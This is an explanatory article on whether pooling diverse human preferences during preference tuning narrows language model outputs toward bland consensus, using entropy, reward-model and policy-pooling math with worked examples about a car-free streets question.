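# Does aggregating diverse preferences push language models toward bland consensus outputs?

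## Policies, preferences and what counts as a bland answer

Chatbots run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of writing, then on judgements about which of its answers are better. This second stage, called preference tuning, makes the model usable but also tends to narrow its range of answers. One explanation is that the judges disagree with one another, and pooling their choices may leave only answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

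That explanation combines two ideas, that pooling preferences might reduce the variety of a model's answers and that the remaining answers might be inoffensive ones from the middle. Either could happen without the other, so it helps to have separate terms for them.

### One question, three answers

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented public, 50% are for expanding them broadly, 30% favor a middle answer of expanding them with exemptions, and 20% are against expansion and would keep access as it is.

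A language model assigns a probability to every reply it might write to a prompt, and the reply a user sees is a draw from those probabilities. These probabilities are the model's policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a policy is a function from situations to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply.

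Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that matched the invented public would have

$$H = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats.}$$

With three possible answers, entropy is highest when all three are equally likely, at ln 3 or about 1.10 nats. A policy that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, and one that answers "for" 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two answers has an entropy of 0.39 nats.

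This entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answers they belong to. If that 90% moves from "for" to "with exemptions", the entropy is still 0.39, although a partisan model has become a centrist one. The entropy also depends on what counts as an answer. A model that always recommends exemptions, but words the recommendation in a thousand ways, has high entropy over texts and zero entropy over positions.

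### How a model learns from comparisons

The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and developers keep a frozen copy of that model as a reference. Raters then see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater feels. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training on it. Today other language models also supply many of the comparisons, though the leading laboratories do not publish the proportion.

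Next, the developers fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gap between two scores affects those probabilities. If 60 of 100 raters pick "for" over "against", the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41, and if 99 of them do, it is about 4.6. A 60–40 split produces the same scores whether it comes from sixty convinced supporters and forty convinced opponents or from a hundred people who barely care and lean slightly toward "for".

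Finally, the developers train the model to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) .$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over replies drawn from the new policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety by preventing mode collapse, the concentration of replies on one or a few high-scoring types. How much variety it preserves depends on β. Suppose the reference model answers "for" half the time and the tuned model always does. The penalty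 is then β ln 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1, which is small compared with the reward gap of 0.41 that a 60–40 split produces.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a separate reward model is unnecessary, because the best policy under this objective determines the rewards, up to a constant that cancels out of every comparison. Their method, DPO, fits the policy directly to the recorded choices and, in theory, reaches the same optimum.

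### Why the raters disagree

People who argue about car-free streets differ over values, such as whether a quiet street matters more than a short drive. Raters also differ in taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds wordy. Some disagreement is noise that arises when raters are tired, misread the prompt or click the wrong button. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a less obvious case, in which a rater has no preference and picks an answer because the task requires one.

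For a long time, outsiders could not estimate how often raters disagreed, or why, because public datasets came with one label per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Leaving aside cases where nobody felt strongly, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and mistakes in the answers in 14% and 24%. The researchers attribute more than three quarters of the disagreement to individual preference, including different readings of a vague prompt.

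Most of the disagreement among raters is probably not noise, but little of it seems political. The prompts are mostly ordinary requests from real users, and raters largely disagree about how long the answer should be and whether it needs bullet points. If pooling preferences flattens anything in data like these, it is most likely style. Arguments about contested public questions need separate evidence.

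Other researchers read disagreement the opposite way, as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human choices, at 38.97%. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a 37% disagreement rate among raters in the same dataset and think much of that disagreement is random. Because the two figures are so close, some of what is counted as noise may be disagreement between raters.

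Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF assumes one true reward function that everybody's choices reflect, with some error. When raters want different things, fitting that single function amounts to using a voting rule that nobody chose and few could describe. Many developers also hold an explicit vote by labeling each pair with the majority choice.

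Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred on pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 80% on pairs where raters were split. Training on every individual judgement instead lowered both averages to about 66%, which made the model less confident but no better at distinguishing pairs that split raters from pairs that didn't.

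Picking a single winner can also discard answers that people found acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Each prompt had three candidate answers, meant to agree, disagree and strike a balance, though they did not always come out that way. Three people judged each set and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, of which a single-winner rule would keep only one. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would give the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure is therefore stronger evidence that these raters accepted answers readily than that they formed distinct camps with different favourites. Even so, a method that records only the best answer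 cannot show that raters found two acceptable.

### Four complaints in one word

"Bland" can mean at least four things, each of which needs a different test. Answers may vary less than they did before tuning. The majority's answer may displace others, appearing far more often than public support for it warrants. Positions may move to the middle, towards answers that most people can accept but few would choose. Or the style may become generic and hedged, whatever position the answer takes. The invented figures below, for the car-free streets question, show each of these occurring without the others.

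| What happens | Before tuning (for / middle / against) | After tuning | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary less | 50 / 30 / 20 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 1.03 → 0.39 |
| Majority's answer crowds out others | 10 / 10 / 80 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| Positions move to the middle | 50 / 30 / 20 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 1.03 → 1.03 |
| Style turns hedged | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.03 → 1.03 |

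In the top row, the model has lost most of its variety because its answers now mostly oppose car-free streets. A group of raters skewed toward that view could cause this, but the result isn't a consensus, since only a fifth of the public holds that view.

Crowding out is measured against the public's views and loss of variety against the untuned model, so one can occur without the other. If web text left the untuned model 80% against a policy that 50% of the public supports, tuning could swing it to 80% "for" without changing the entropy. The two probably occur together more often. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that gives the minimum wage 99% of its probability has lost nearly all its variety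 (about 0.07 nats, compared with 1.17 in the survey) and almost never gives the answers that the other 45% chose. It still hasn't moved to the middle, because raising the minimum wage is a definite position with plenty of opponents.

A move to the middle need not reduce variety. In the third row, "for" and "with exemptions" have swapped shares, so the answer that 30% of people favour is now the most common one. The swap leaves entropy unchanged, so a measure of entropy would not show this move.

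A model can hedge more while still taking each position as often as before. For example, it may recommend broad expansion at the same rate but now open by observing that urban planning involves many considerations and close by suggesting a talk with local stakeholders. If it words these hedges differently each time, even a count of distinct texts may show no loss of variety. A model can also give a middle answer without hedging, such as "expand them, exempt buses and disabled drivers, and start in March".

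### Two ideas of a good answer to a divided public

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separated several ideals that earlier discussion had left vague, and two of them matter most here.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half of residents want to expand car-free streets, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to leave things alone, the model would argue for each position to the same share of its users. Picking a resident at random to answer each user would give the same distribution, which statisticians call a mixture.

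Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views, which a single reply can do. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a sizeable part of the population agrees with it. Every user who asked about the streets would get roughly the same reply, setting out all three views.

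A model can therefore do well by one ideal and badly by the other. An Overton-pluralistic model may have almost no entropy, because it gives everyone the same survey of opinion. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that preference tuning moves models in this direction. They asked versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 434 short questions on disputed topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The untuned model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly gave both sides, and its five replies to a question matched each other more often. This makes the chat version less pluralistic by the distributional standard but more so by the Overton one. However, the "both" category only loosely matches the complaints above, because it covers careful accounts of two positions as well as noncommittal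 replies, and neither is the same as recommending a position in between.

Rafailov and colleagues object to copying the public because a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe but should not assert it in half its replies. Copying the public also requires choosing which public to copy, and an overall match can hide large errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal-sized groups, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20%, where a model that swaps the two groups still gets the total exactly right. Overton pluralism invites false balance if the window is drawn badly, and it needs space to survey opinion, which a multiple-choice question doesn't provide. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for some randomness on controversial questions, arguing that any fixed answer will leave out considerations that matter to one side.

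On the figures above, a model that always recommended exemptions would fail both standards, because 70% of residents would never see their view given as the answer and every reply would omit two reasonable positions. If 95% of residents wanted exemptions, the distributional standard would require a model very close to this one, with similarly low entropy.

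## What multiplying policies does to the answers

Suppose each camp in the argument over car-free streets had a model tuned only on its own choices, and the city wanted one model for everyone. The city could average the models' probabilities or multiply them. This section focuses on multiplication because, in theory, tuning one model on the average of several people's rewards gives the same policy as multiplying the models tuned on each person's rewards alone. The effects of multiplying are easiest to see with two models and three possible answers.

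### Averaging, pooling and multiplying at full strength

Call the separate models members. Member $i$ gives answer $o$ the probability $P_i(o)$ and has a weight $\beta_i$, and the weights sum to one. A mixture is the weighted arithmetic average,

$$P_{\text{mix}}(o)=\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o),$$

and a multiplicative pool is the weighted geometric average,

$$P_{\text{pool}}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},\qquad Z=\sum_{o'}\prod_i P_i(o')^{\beta_i},$$

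where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The product of experts, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1999, drops the weights and multiplies the members at full strength:

$$P_{\text{prod}}(o)=\frac{\prod_i P_i(o)}{\sum_{o'}\prod_i P_i(o')} .$$

With $n$ members of equal weight, the product is the pool raised to the power $n$ and rescaled. This makes likely answers even more likely relative to unlikely ones, so the product has less entropy than the pool unless the pool's answers are all equally likely.

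Many writers use "product" for both the pool and full-strength multiplication, which hides a large difference. Suppose ten identical members each match the invented public, with 50% on "for", 30% on the middle answer and 20% on "against". The mixture and the pool leave that policy unchanged, but full-strength multiplication gives "for" 99.4% of the probability. Since the members all agree, the variety is lost only because the same opinion is counted ten times. The most common answer crowds out the others, with no shift toward the middle answer.

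Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the pool and the mixture from the KL divergence, which is also used to penalise a tuned model for straying from its reference. The pool is the policy $P$ that minimises $\sum_i \beta_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_i)$, and the mixture minimises $\sum_i \beta_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,P)$. The order matters because the divergence averages over answers drawn from the first policy. The pool's objective is large if the combined policy often gives an answer that is very unlikely under some member's policy, while the mixture's is large if the combined policy rarely gives an answer that some member gives often. A little algebra shows that the product minimises $\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_i) + (n-1)H(P)$, which is the pool's objective for equal weights (scaled up by $n$) plus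 a penalty on entropy.

A member that gives an answer zero probability removes it from the pool, however much probability the other members give it. Lee and colleagues call this the veto effect. Language models give almost every text some probability, so their vetoes are only partial, but a partial veto can still be strong. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) combines a forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance with one who gives it 50%. The mixture gives the event about 25%, and the pool gives it about 3%. No member has a matching power to force an answer in, because a member that gives an answer 50% can at most double that probability but can cut it by a factor of 500 or of five million.

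This asymmetry is probably the best mathematical reason to expect inoffensive answers. An answer does well in the pool if no member gives it a very low probability, even if none ranks it first. However, a low probability doesn't always reflect a preference against an answer, since the answer may just be unfamiliar to the model.

### Moderate and entrenched pairs

In this example, supporters and opponents of car-free streets have one model each, with equal weights. In a moderate pair, each model gives its own side's answer 60% of the time, the middle answer (expanding with exemptions) 35% and the opposite side's answer 5%. In an entrenched pair, each model gives its own side's answer 98% of the time and each of the other two answers 1%.

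| Policy | For | Against | Middle | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate supporters' model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Moderate pair, mixture | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| Moderate pair, pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Moderate pair, product | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Entrenched supporters' model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Entrenched pair, mixture | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
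| Entrenched pair, pool | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.85 |
| Entrenched pair, product | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 | 0.72 |

For the moderate pair's pool, the geometric average is √(0.60 × 0.05) = 0.173 for each side's answer and 0.35 for the middle. These add up to $Z$ = 0.696, so the middle answer's probability is 0.35/0.696, or about 0.50. The middle answer therefore rises from 35% to about half in the geometric average and two thirds in the product, which is the pattern critics of pooling have in mind. Even so, all three combined policies are more varied than either member. The geometric average and the product are less varied only in comparison with the mixture.

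For the entrenched pair, the middle answer's probability rises almost fivefold in the pool, but only to 4.8%. Because the added probability goes to an answer that was very rare, the pool has more entropy than the mixture. So multiplying policies doesn't always reduce variety or make the middle answer common.

In both pairs, suppose each model gives its own side probability $a$, the other side $b$ and the middle $q$. The middle is the pool's most common answer when $q > \sqrt{ab}$. In the mixture, $q$ has to exceed $(a+b)/2$, which is higher whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. When $q$ is between these two thresholds, the middle is the most common answer in the pool but not in the mixture. With $a$ = 0.70, $b$ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.25, the mixture gives the middle answer 25% and each side 37.5%, while the pool gives the middle 40% and each side 30%. The middle goes from least common to most common,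 but entropy rises slightly, from 1.08 to 1.09, so anyone measuring only variety would report an improvement.

The condition also shows that the outcome depends heavily on $b$, the probability each side gives its opponents' answer. If $b$ were zero, both sides' answers would have zero probability in the pool and the middle answer would have 100%, even if each model had given it only 1%. In the entrenched pair, the 1% that each side gives the other's answer prevents this. The middle answer can therefore win because each side has ruled out the other's answer, even if neither gives the middle much probability.

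If two members are certain of opposite answers and there is no third answer, multiplying their policies gives zero for every answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that both the pool and the product are then zero divided by zero. Software that returns an even split in this case is following a convention that somebody added.

### What agreement guarantees

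Unless its members are identical, the pool always gives an answer on which they agree more probability than the mixture does. A weighted geometric average is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic average, and the two are equal only when the numbers averaged are equal. Summing over all answers therefore gives $Z \le 1$, with equality only if the members are identical. If every member gives an answer the same probability $q$, the mixture also gives it $q$, and the pool gives it $q/Z$. That answer gains by a factor of $1/Z$ relative to the mixture, and no answer gains by a larger factor.

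This factor is 1.44 for the moderate pair and 4.8 for the entrenched one. Lee and colleagues' derivation explains the difference by showing that $-\ln Z$ is the smallest average divergence from the members that any single policy can achieve. The more the members disagree about everything else, the more multiplying their policies boosts whatever they agree on.

The product has no such guarantee. With two members, an answer to which both give probability $q$ becomes more likely only if $q$ is larger than $\sum_o P_1(o)P_2(o)$, the chance that the two would independently give the same answer. That chance is 18% for the moderate pair, so the middle answer becomes more likely. For the entrenched pair it is 2%, and the middle answer falls from 1% to 0.5%.

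Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, place the two averages in a larger family:

$$P(o)\propto\Big(\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

Setting τ to 1 gives the mixture, and letting it approach 0 gives the pool, which Chan and colleagues call the product. At the upper extreme of τ, the rule takes the largest probability any member gives an answer, and at the lower extreme it takes the smallest. Chan and colleagues call a rule consensus-seeking when τ is zero or below, because any member can remove an answer by giving it zero probability. They call the other rules coverage-seeking, because an answer stays in if any member supports it. For the moderate pair, the middle answer's share rises from 23% under the maximum rule to 35% in the mixture, 50% in the pool and 78% under the minimum rule.

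Multiplying policies favours answers that all the models give fairly high probability, whether or not those answers are compromises. If both models gave 35% to a joke about parking instead of to exemptions, the joke would rise to 50% in the pool.

### Positions on a scale

Some questions, such as how many streets to close, do have a literal middle. Suppose two members have bell-shaped (Gaussian) policies with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a downward parabola, and averaging two parabolas of equal width gives another of the same width, centred midway between them. The pool is therefore a Gaussian centred at $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The product adds the parabolas instead of averaging them, so it has the same centre and half the variance. The mixture keeps both bell curves and, with equal weights, has two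 peaks when their centres are more than $2\sigma$ apart.

Suppose the opponents' model centres on 10 streets, the supporters' on 40, and both have a standard deviation of 5. The mixture's answers fall near 10 or 40. The pool's answers fall near 25, where each member's probability density is only about 1% of its peak. The pool is as concentrated there as it would be if both members had centred on 25, so you can't detect the disagreement from its width. It has exactly as much entropy as each member, so its answers are no less varied than either side's. The product has 0.35 nats less entropy than the pool.

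*Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) mentions this tendency toward a single peak as one reason multiplicative pooling is popular among statisticians. The tendency depends on the shape of the members' policies. When the policies are Gaussian, each side gives the other's favourite answer so little probability that the product almost rules it out. The entrenched pair kept both peaks because each side's model still gave the other side's answer at least 1%. Which case better describes language models depends on how little probability tuning leaves for the opposing position, which is an empirical question.

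The narrowing is well established for Gaussians. In *PrefPoE*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) multiplied two Gaussian policies to control simulated walking robots and proved that the combined policy's total variance can't exceed the main policy's. In their experiments, the combined policy still kept exploring during training, while the entropy of a standard method collapsed. Whether repeated multiplication leads to collapse seems to depend on the rest of the training process too.

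### When the agreed answer is the right one

Multiplying policies can favor an answer that isn't bland. In another of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, two forecasters consider three outcomes. One has strong evidence against the first outcome, so gives it 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The other has equally strong evidence against the second outcome and treats it the same way. The mixture gives the third outcome about 50%. The pool gives it 94.6%, which is close to what a sensible person would conclude after hearing both forecasters, because their combined evidence makes the third outcome likely.

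This reasoning requires that the forecasters' probabilities are accurate and reflect evidence about a fact. Tammet and colleagues work out when each rule for combining two reports on a yes-or-no question is correct. Averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Full multiplication is correct when both sources started from even odds and then saw independent evidence. The geometric pool is correct when, for example, both sources are repeating the same evidence. For reports of 30% and 80%, the three rules give 55%, 63% and 57%, respectively. Roche similarly points out that weights that sum to one treat the sources as fully redundant and tend to give cautious results, whereas full-strength multiplication treats them as independent and gives overconfident results if they aren't.

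Raters who each spot a different factual error in an answer fit the model of independent evidence fairly well, so it is reasonable to let any one of them reject the answer. But when some residents want a quiet street and others want a short drive, neither side has evidence about a hidden fact that would settle the matter, so the accuracy argument for multiplication doesn't apply. A different argument is needed for choosing an answer both sides can tolerate over one that half of them want.

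### Can every member gain?

Lee and colleagues offer something like such an argument, although their subject is the inner workings of neural networks. They model a network as a coalition of subagents, each represented by a probability distribution over outcomes, and ask when joining the coalition makes every subagent better off. They measure a member's welfare from an outcome by the logarithm of the probability that the member itself gives to that outcome. A member's welfare gap is its expected welfare under the combined policy $P$ minus its expected welfare under its own policy $P_i$:

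$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ln P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ln P_i]=H(P_i)-H(P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

The second form follows because $\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ln P_i]$ equals $-H(P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P_i)$ and $\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ln P_i]$ equals $-H(P_i)$. Since the divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the combined policy has lower entropy than the member's own policy. For all members to gain, the combined policy must be less varied than each member's policy.

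This rules out mixtures. A mixture of different policies has more entropy than the weighted average of its members' entropies, so at least one member has less entropy than the mixture and is worse off for joining. Lee and colleagues compare a mixture to a random dictatorship, in which one member is picked at random to answer and may give an answer the others detest.

With only two possible outcomes, pooling two members who disagree can't benefit both. If member $i$ gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, the member's gain is $(x-x_i)\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$, where $x$ always lies between the two members' probabilities. If the members give the first outcome 90% and 60%, the pool gives it 79%. The 60% member gains 0.08 nats and the 90% member loses 0.25. If the members are on opposite sides of 50%, both lose.

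With three possible answers, both members can gain from multiplying their policies. Suppose one member gives 8% to "for", 2% to "against" and 90% to a middle answer, and the other swaps the first two figures. The geometric averages are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.90, which sum to 0.98. After rescaling, the middle answer has 91.8% and each side has 4.1%. Entropy falls from 0.375 nats for each member to 0.339 in the pool, and the divergence from each member is 0.020, so each member gains about 0.016 nats. Each would lose about 0.042 nats in the mixture.

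Lee and colleagues' general proof has the same structure. Every member gives almost all its probability to a shared "default" outcome and a little to a private outcome of its own. Pooling nearly eliminates the private outcomes, and every member counts as better off. This resembles the blandness complaint on a small scale, except that the members agreed almost completely to begin with. The moderate pair's members, who do disagree, lose 0.58 nats each in the pool and 0.68 in the mixture. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for some groups, no choice of positive weights makes every member better off. Their theorems therefore don't show that a divided public gains from pooling.

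The choice of welfare measure is also open to question. Lee and colleagues use log probability because networks learn by maximising the log probability of their training text. But training adjusts a model's probabilities to fit fixed text, whereas the welfare measure holds a member's probabilities fixed and ranks outcomes by them. A system trained on the same kind of objective to predict rain may give rain a high probability, but it doesn't follow that rain is good for the system.

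Using log probability as welfare also rewards uniformity. A member that gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected welfare of −1.03 under its own policy and −0.69 under a policy that always answers "for". If those percentages describe how often a resident would like a model to voice each position, hearing only one of them would count as an improvement. Lee and colleagues give another construction, with freely chosen welfare functions. Each member nearly always produces one outcome but most values the outcome that the next member produces, and the last member most values the first member's. The pool then gives every outcome the same probability, which is as varied as a policy can be, and every member gains. So the result that a joint gain requires less variety depends on using log probability as welfare and doesn't follow from pooling alone.

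### Multiplying word by word

The examples so far treat an answer as a single item, but a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Combining models at decoding time, meaning while they write, usually involves combining their next-token probabilities at each step. One way is to take a suitably weighted sum of the models' raw scores for each token, which amounts to a multiplicative pool over the next token.

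A pool of next tokens is not a pool of answers. Write $Z_t$ for the rescaling factor at step $t$. Multiplying the steps together gives the answer $y$ the probability

$$P_{\text{token}}(y)=\frac{\prod_i P_i(y)^{\beta_i}}{\prod_t Z_t},$$

whereas a pool of whole answers divides every answer by the same $Z$. Each $Z_t$ depends on the words already written, and it is small where the members disagree about what comes next. Dividing by a small number restores the probability that the disagreement had removed. A route that leads into disagreement therefore pays no price for it.

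Chan and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, gave to continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who also wrote. Combined token by token, the probabilities favoured generic completions such as "a great guy" over "Carl Sagan". In an invented example that shows how this happens, an author model and a physicist model both begin with "a" 90% of the time and "Carl" 10%, and both always follow "Carl" with "Sagan". After "a", the author model writes "novelist" 89% of the time, "theorist" 1% and "great guy" 10%, while the physicist model writes "theorist" 89% of the time, "novelist" 1% and "great guy" 10%.

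| Completion | Author model | Physicist model | Pool of whole answers | Pool of next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| a great guy | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| a novelist | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| a theorist | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The members agree about both "Carl Sagan" and "a great guy", so pooling whole answers raises both probabilities by the same factor, and "Carl Sagan" stays more likely. Pooling word by word leaves the probabilities for the first word unchanged, because the members agree about them. Their disagreement about what follows "a" then raises the probability only of completions that begin with "a", and "a great guy" becomes three times as likely as "Carl Sagan".

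Chan and colleagues scored 200 completions with both methods and compared the results with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" to see which method came closer to what a user would want. The correlation was 0.958 for whole answers and 0.090 for the token-by-token version. The test used one pair of prompts on a small, old model, so the exact figures mean little, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. Preference tuning usually scores complete answers, so in theory it should avoid this particular source of generic text.

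Averaging has a similar problem. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (1999) consider two people's beliefs about two yes-or-no events, one of which may depend on the other. Averaging their probabilities for the first event, then for the second given the first, and multiplying the results gives a 30% chance of both events. Taking the events in the opposite order gives 33%, and averaging the joint probabilities directly gives 36%. Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule that respects unanimity and avoids a dictator can combine such conditional probabilities piece by piece and still give a result that is independent of the order. A language model works in only one order, from the first word to the last, so the inconsistency isn't visible.

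Word-by-word pooling can also produce nonsense. *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (2018) averaged three models' log probabilities at each step and found that quality dropped significantly. The paper suggests that the models had learned different sentence structures, which made the combined sentences incoherent. It switched to collecting complete sentences from each model and ranking them.

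Pooling whole answers still leaves a problem, because it compares texts rather than positions. Pennock and Wellman report a result by the statistician Christian Genest that, among rules that respect unanimity, only the mixture gives the same result whether outcomes are grouped before or after combining. Suppose the moderate pair's models both recommend exemptions 35% of the time but word the recommendation differently, so that each gives its own wording 34% and the other's 1%. If the two sides' answers have only one wording each, the middle position's share of the pool falls from 50% to 25%, below the 35% it gets in the mixture. If instead the models share a stock phrase for the middle answer and word the two sides' answers differently to the same degree, the middle's share rises to 75%. Multiplying texts therefore favors shared phrasing as well as shared opinion. This can make style generic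 even where the positions are nowhere near the middle, and the effect would be strongest for whatever every member words in the same way.

No one appears to have measured how far this happens in practice when modern models are combined at decoding time. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, or pairs of prompts for one model, on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as school mathematics and database queries. Rules that favour agreement generally beat the better member of the pair, except on multiple-choice questions, and taking the minimum did best overall. A mixture can't beat its better member on average accuracy. These results fit the view that models share correct answers more than they share mistakes. But Chan and colleagues did not report how varied the combined models' answers were or test open-ended writing, where blandness would be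 most noticeable.

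## How preference tuning multiplies policies

Developers normally tune one model on rewards meant to represent everybody, rather than tuning a separate chatbot for each camp and multiplying the results. The two methods would be equivalent if the rewards were the average of what each camp wants, but developers rarely know what each camp wants. They have a pool of recorded choices, and fitting one reward model to it works more like an election than an average.

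### The policy that tuning aims at

Under the tuning objective (average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model), the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, and put the result into the objective for an arbitrary policy $q$. The reference model cancels:

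$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every $q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so only $q=\pi^*$ is optimal. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives this argument and points out that multiplying the rewards and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The effect of setting $\beta$ to 0.1 therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

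For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ drops out and only the odds remain:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Tuning multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. A 60–40 split among raters produces a gap of 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the factor is about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives the more popular one 98% of the time.

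### Averaging rewards

Suppose group $i$ has its own reward $r_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to one. Tuned alone, the group would get a policy $\pi_i$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. Pooling those policies multiplicatively gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\sum_i w_i}\;e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}\;=\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\;e^{\bar r/\beta},$$

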